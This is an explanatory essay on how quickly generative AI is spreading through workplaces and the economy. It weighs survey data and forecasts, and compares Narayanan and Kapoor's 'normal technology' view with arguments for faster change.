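The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming ran the survey of individuals. In November 2025, 41% of workers used generative AI for their jobs, up 9.7 percentage points in a year. About 35% had used it in the previous week, but only 12% had used it every day. Daily use grew at about the same rate as overall use, so the share of users who used it daily did not rise much.

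Their August 2024 survey is the source of the earlier estimate that AI assisted 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, this would raise labour productivity by 0.125% to 0.875%. Those ranges imply that AI saves about a quarter of the time people spend using it. At that rate, even assisting 20% of working hours would raise productivity by only about 5%.

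Executives don't use AI much either. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 of them in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Although 69% of firms used AI, the executives used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week, slightly less than 4% of a 40-hour week. Nine in ten reported that AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years. These results are consistent with the gains researchers found among programmers and customer-support workers. If a firm used AI for 4% of its hours and became 15% more productive in those hours, total output would rise by about 0.6%, and few executives would notice.

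Most firms that use AI use it lightly and in only a few business functions. In the Census working paper, 57% of the firms using AI used it in three or fewer functions, most often sales and marketing. Two thirds used it only to assist people with tasks.

### Comparing AI with the personal computer

Bick, Blandin and Deming also found that generative AI had spread faster than the personal computer. About 40% of American adults used generative AI within two years of its first mass-market product, compared with 20% for computers within three years.

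The result depends on the starting date chosen for each technology. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, less than two years before the August 2024 survey. But OpenAI had been selling access to GPT-3, an earlier language model, since 2020, and counting from then would double the time that AI took. Counting personal computers from the Apple II, which went on sale in 1977, instead of IBM's first PC in 1981 would add four years to their time and make AI look even faster by comparison. No choice is obviously right, because a product can be on sale for years before it is useful to most people.

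The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote the Knight Institute essay, raise a different objection. A computer in the 1980s was expensive, and somebody who bought one probably used it a lot, while a chatbot costs nothing to try. They suggest that generative AI may have spread much more slowly than the PC when measured by hours of use. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) replies that AI is more like search engines, social media or the smartphone than the PC, and that all of these took off within years. It adds that surveys of adults miss companies whose software calls a model directly, and probably the heaviest individual users too.

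Another popular comparison is a chart showing that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, faster than Facebook, Netflix or Spotify. In a 2025 follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor point out that social networks are of little use until your friends join, that Spotify was invitation-only at first and that Netflix charged a subscription. ChatGPT then took about a year to go from 100 million users to 200 million, which is still rapid growth but far slower than the chart suggests.

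### The case for decades

Narayanan and Kapoor call AI a "normal technology", meaning one like electricity or the internet. They expect its effects to be profound but to take decades, even if AI research speeds up without limit, because of what has to happen after a capability exists.

Much of the dispute concerns learning from use. The game-playing program AlphaZero taught itself chess in hours by playing against itself, which was possible because losing a game does no harm. Self-driving cars also improved through repeated practice, as better software allowed driving in more realistic conditions, which produced better data. But a mistake on the road can kill someone, so developers could expand the driving only a little each round, and the process took more than two decades. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same gradual progress from agents that book travel or deal with customers. Mistakes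 there do much less harm, but still too much for an agent to learn by making thousands of them.

People adopt new methods more slowly where errors are serious. Narayanan and Kapoor listed about 50 uses of software for making decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime or mistreat a child. Most relied on simple statistical methods that are decades old. One reason is that testers can miss an error in a complex model with many inputs that they would see in a simple one. Their example is the hospital sepsis tool, which had learned from doctors' prescriptions of antibiotics.

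Their main historical example is the electrification of factories. Economists could find little effect of electric power on productivity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station. Factory owners who switched to electricity without changing anything else gained little. The gains came when they redesigned whole buildings around production lines, gave workers more autonomy, and changed how they hired and trained them. Each industry had to find the right arrangement by experiment.

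Offices may be in a similar position. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that earlier software has already sped up the parts of a job that are easy to speed up, so the remaining bottlenecks are often things AI doesn't affect, such as regulation. A law firm that drafts faster may simply provoke its opponent to file more documents.

They also distinguish deployment from diffusion. A company can give hundreds of millions of people a new capability overnight, but most of them may ignore it. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of its users chose one on any given day. An American Medical Association survey found that most doctors used AI, but that included using it to transcribe their notes. The share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024.

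### The case for faster change

The history of electricity may be a poor guide to how fast AI will spread, because AI needs little new equipment. To electrify, a factory owner had to buy motors and eventually put up a new building, whereas an accountant with a laptop can start using a new model the day it comes out. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that instant deployment has removed one obstacle, but think it has made diffusion only slightly faster.

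Their own example of the neglected reasoning models suggests that some of the other obstacles are weaker than they look. When OpenAI released GPT-5, ChatGPT began choosing automatically when to reason at length, and use of those models rose dramatically. Users did not have to learn anything or change their habits, because OpenAI had redesigned the product.

AI may also help companies adopt it. Connecting a model to an old accounting system has usually required programmers, and coding agents can now do some of that work. In McKinsey's survey, 32% of respondents said their organisation had decided against buying some software because it could build the features itself with such tools. This is a sign that custom software is getting cheaper, but it doesn't show that the software worked well or that the companies changed anything else. Agents can't yet settle who is responsible for a mistake or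 persuade two departments to share their records.

A stronger possibility is that AI takes over the role of a remote employee. A company that hires a bookkeeper who works from home doesn't reorganise itself around her. She reads the files, asks colleagues how things are done and gradually learns the unwritten rules. If an AI system could do the same, the company could skip the kind of redesign that delayed the gains from electricity. The critic thinks this sets AI apart from every earlier technology, because it imitates human thought rather than only assisting it. Current agents are a long way from filling that role. They still fail most of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, though their scores have risen quickly.

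Slow adoption by customers also need not slow AI research, because a developer can use its newest model in its own laboratory before selling it. If this speeds up research, the next model will arrive sooner and may do even more of the research that follows. Customers who took years to adopt a weak system might then be offered one that could learn their business in days. This loop, known as recursive self-improvement, is central for Scott Alexander, who co-wrote AI 2027, a widely read scenario in which AI rapidly becomes superintelligent. In his reply to the Knight Institute essay, he was surprised that the essay barely mentioned it.

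Narayanan and Kapoor answer that improving a system's design doesn't remove limits outside the system, such as the need to test it on real patients or to change a law. They also believe researchers are nowhere near a self-improvement loop. In a footnote, though, they accept that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI does achieve it.

Not all of their critics dispute the timing. *AI is Not Normal Technology* says they are probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035. Its objection is that the slowness of institutions is evidence about those institutions, not about how far AI could eventually change human life. That may be true, but it does little to weaken a forecast of adoption over the next ten years.

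### Where the disagreement lies

Much of the dispute is about how well AI skills carry over to new settings without local experience. Narayanan and Kapoor expect developers to keep starting over in new sectors, partly because firms are reluctant to share the private data that would let one firm's AI learn from another's. If a general model can instead learn a new workplace from its documents and a few weeks of correction, the local work would still be necessary but would take weeks rather than years. Some radiology tools lose accuracy at new hospitals, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view, but those tools are narrow and can't ask anyone questions, and there is less evidence on general models.

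The two sides also differ on how quickly firms can reorganise. Outside a small group of high performers, only about a quarter of McKinsey's respondents said their organisations had redesigned their workflows around AI. The share reporting any contribution to operating profit was 37%, about the same as in 2025, even though more organisations were scaling AI. The share of large companies scaling agents rose from 27% in 2025 to 40% in 2026, while the share of smaller ones stayed at 22%. New firms could also speed up reorganisation, because a company that starts out with AI has no old workflow to redesign. Yotzov and colleagues found higher use at younger and more productive firms. If those firms take customers from their rivals, an economy can reorganise even if most of its existing companies don't.

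Competition may be less effective against legal limits. A bank that sees a rival cut its costs has a strong reason to follow, but a hospital that sees the same still can't change who must sign a scan report. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of air traffic control, which still runs on mid-20th-century technology even though everyone can see the drawbacks. However, companies can lobby for new laws, and governments may relax rules if they fear falling behind other countries. Legal limits also vary greatly from place to place. The robotaxi cases include a permit delay of perhaps weeks in San Diego and a ban on driverless service in New York, and no general rule about whether competition or law prevails would have predicted both.

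### Forecasts and how they turned out

The Census survey also asks businesses whether they expect to use AI in the next six months, so it produces regular forecasts that can be checked. The first and third rows of the table come from a US Bureau of Economic Analysis comparison described by TechInformed. The other rows come from Allen, the US Census Bureau, and Tinkoff and colleagues.

| Forecast | Outcome |
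|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2023: the share of businesses using AI will grow by more than a quarter in six months | It grew by 14% |
| Start of 2025: about 9% of businesses will use AI within six months | About 9% by the end of June |
| Fourth quarter of 2025: over 20% will use AI within six months | Just over 21% in the second quarter of 2026 |
| Spring 2026: at most 23% will use AI within six months | 24.6% by early October |
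| 2025 McKinsey survey: 32% of respondents expect AI to reduce their organisation's workforce within a year | About half that share reported a reduction |

Businesses at first overestimated how much they would use AI, then predicted it about right, and most recently underestimated it. The totals can hide mistakes by individual firms, since one that planned to use AI and didn't can cancel out one that adopted it unexpectedly. Even so, what businesses say they will do in the next six months is a reasonable starting point for a forecast. Their expectations about jobs have been much less reliable, and in 2026 the share expecting a reduction rose again, to 39%.

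Longer forecasts can't be checked yet. The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expect AI to raise productivity at their firms by 1.4% on average over three years and to cut employment by 0.7%. Employees expect it to raise employment by 0.5%. By 2029 researchers can ask the same firms what happened, but the answers will again depend on each firm's opinion of what AI caused.

Narayanan and Kapoor's forecasts are harder to score. In an exchange with the AI 2027 team, they say the world in 2027 will be pretty much like 2025, which almost any outcome short of catastrophe could satisfy. They also make two specific predictions, that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. But these predictions are about capability, and could prove wrong without AI spreading any faster.

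A forecast of adoption can clearly fail only if it specifies the survey, the wording and the weighting. For example, it could predict that 35% of American employer businesses will answer yes to the Census question in November 2027, which is roughly where the pace of April to October 2026 would lead. A much higher result would be hard to reconcile with the slowest forecasts, and a much lower one would count against the fastest. But only a survey of hours spent using AI could show whether firms had done more than use a chatbot once in two weeks.
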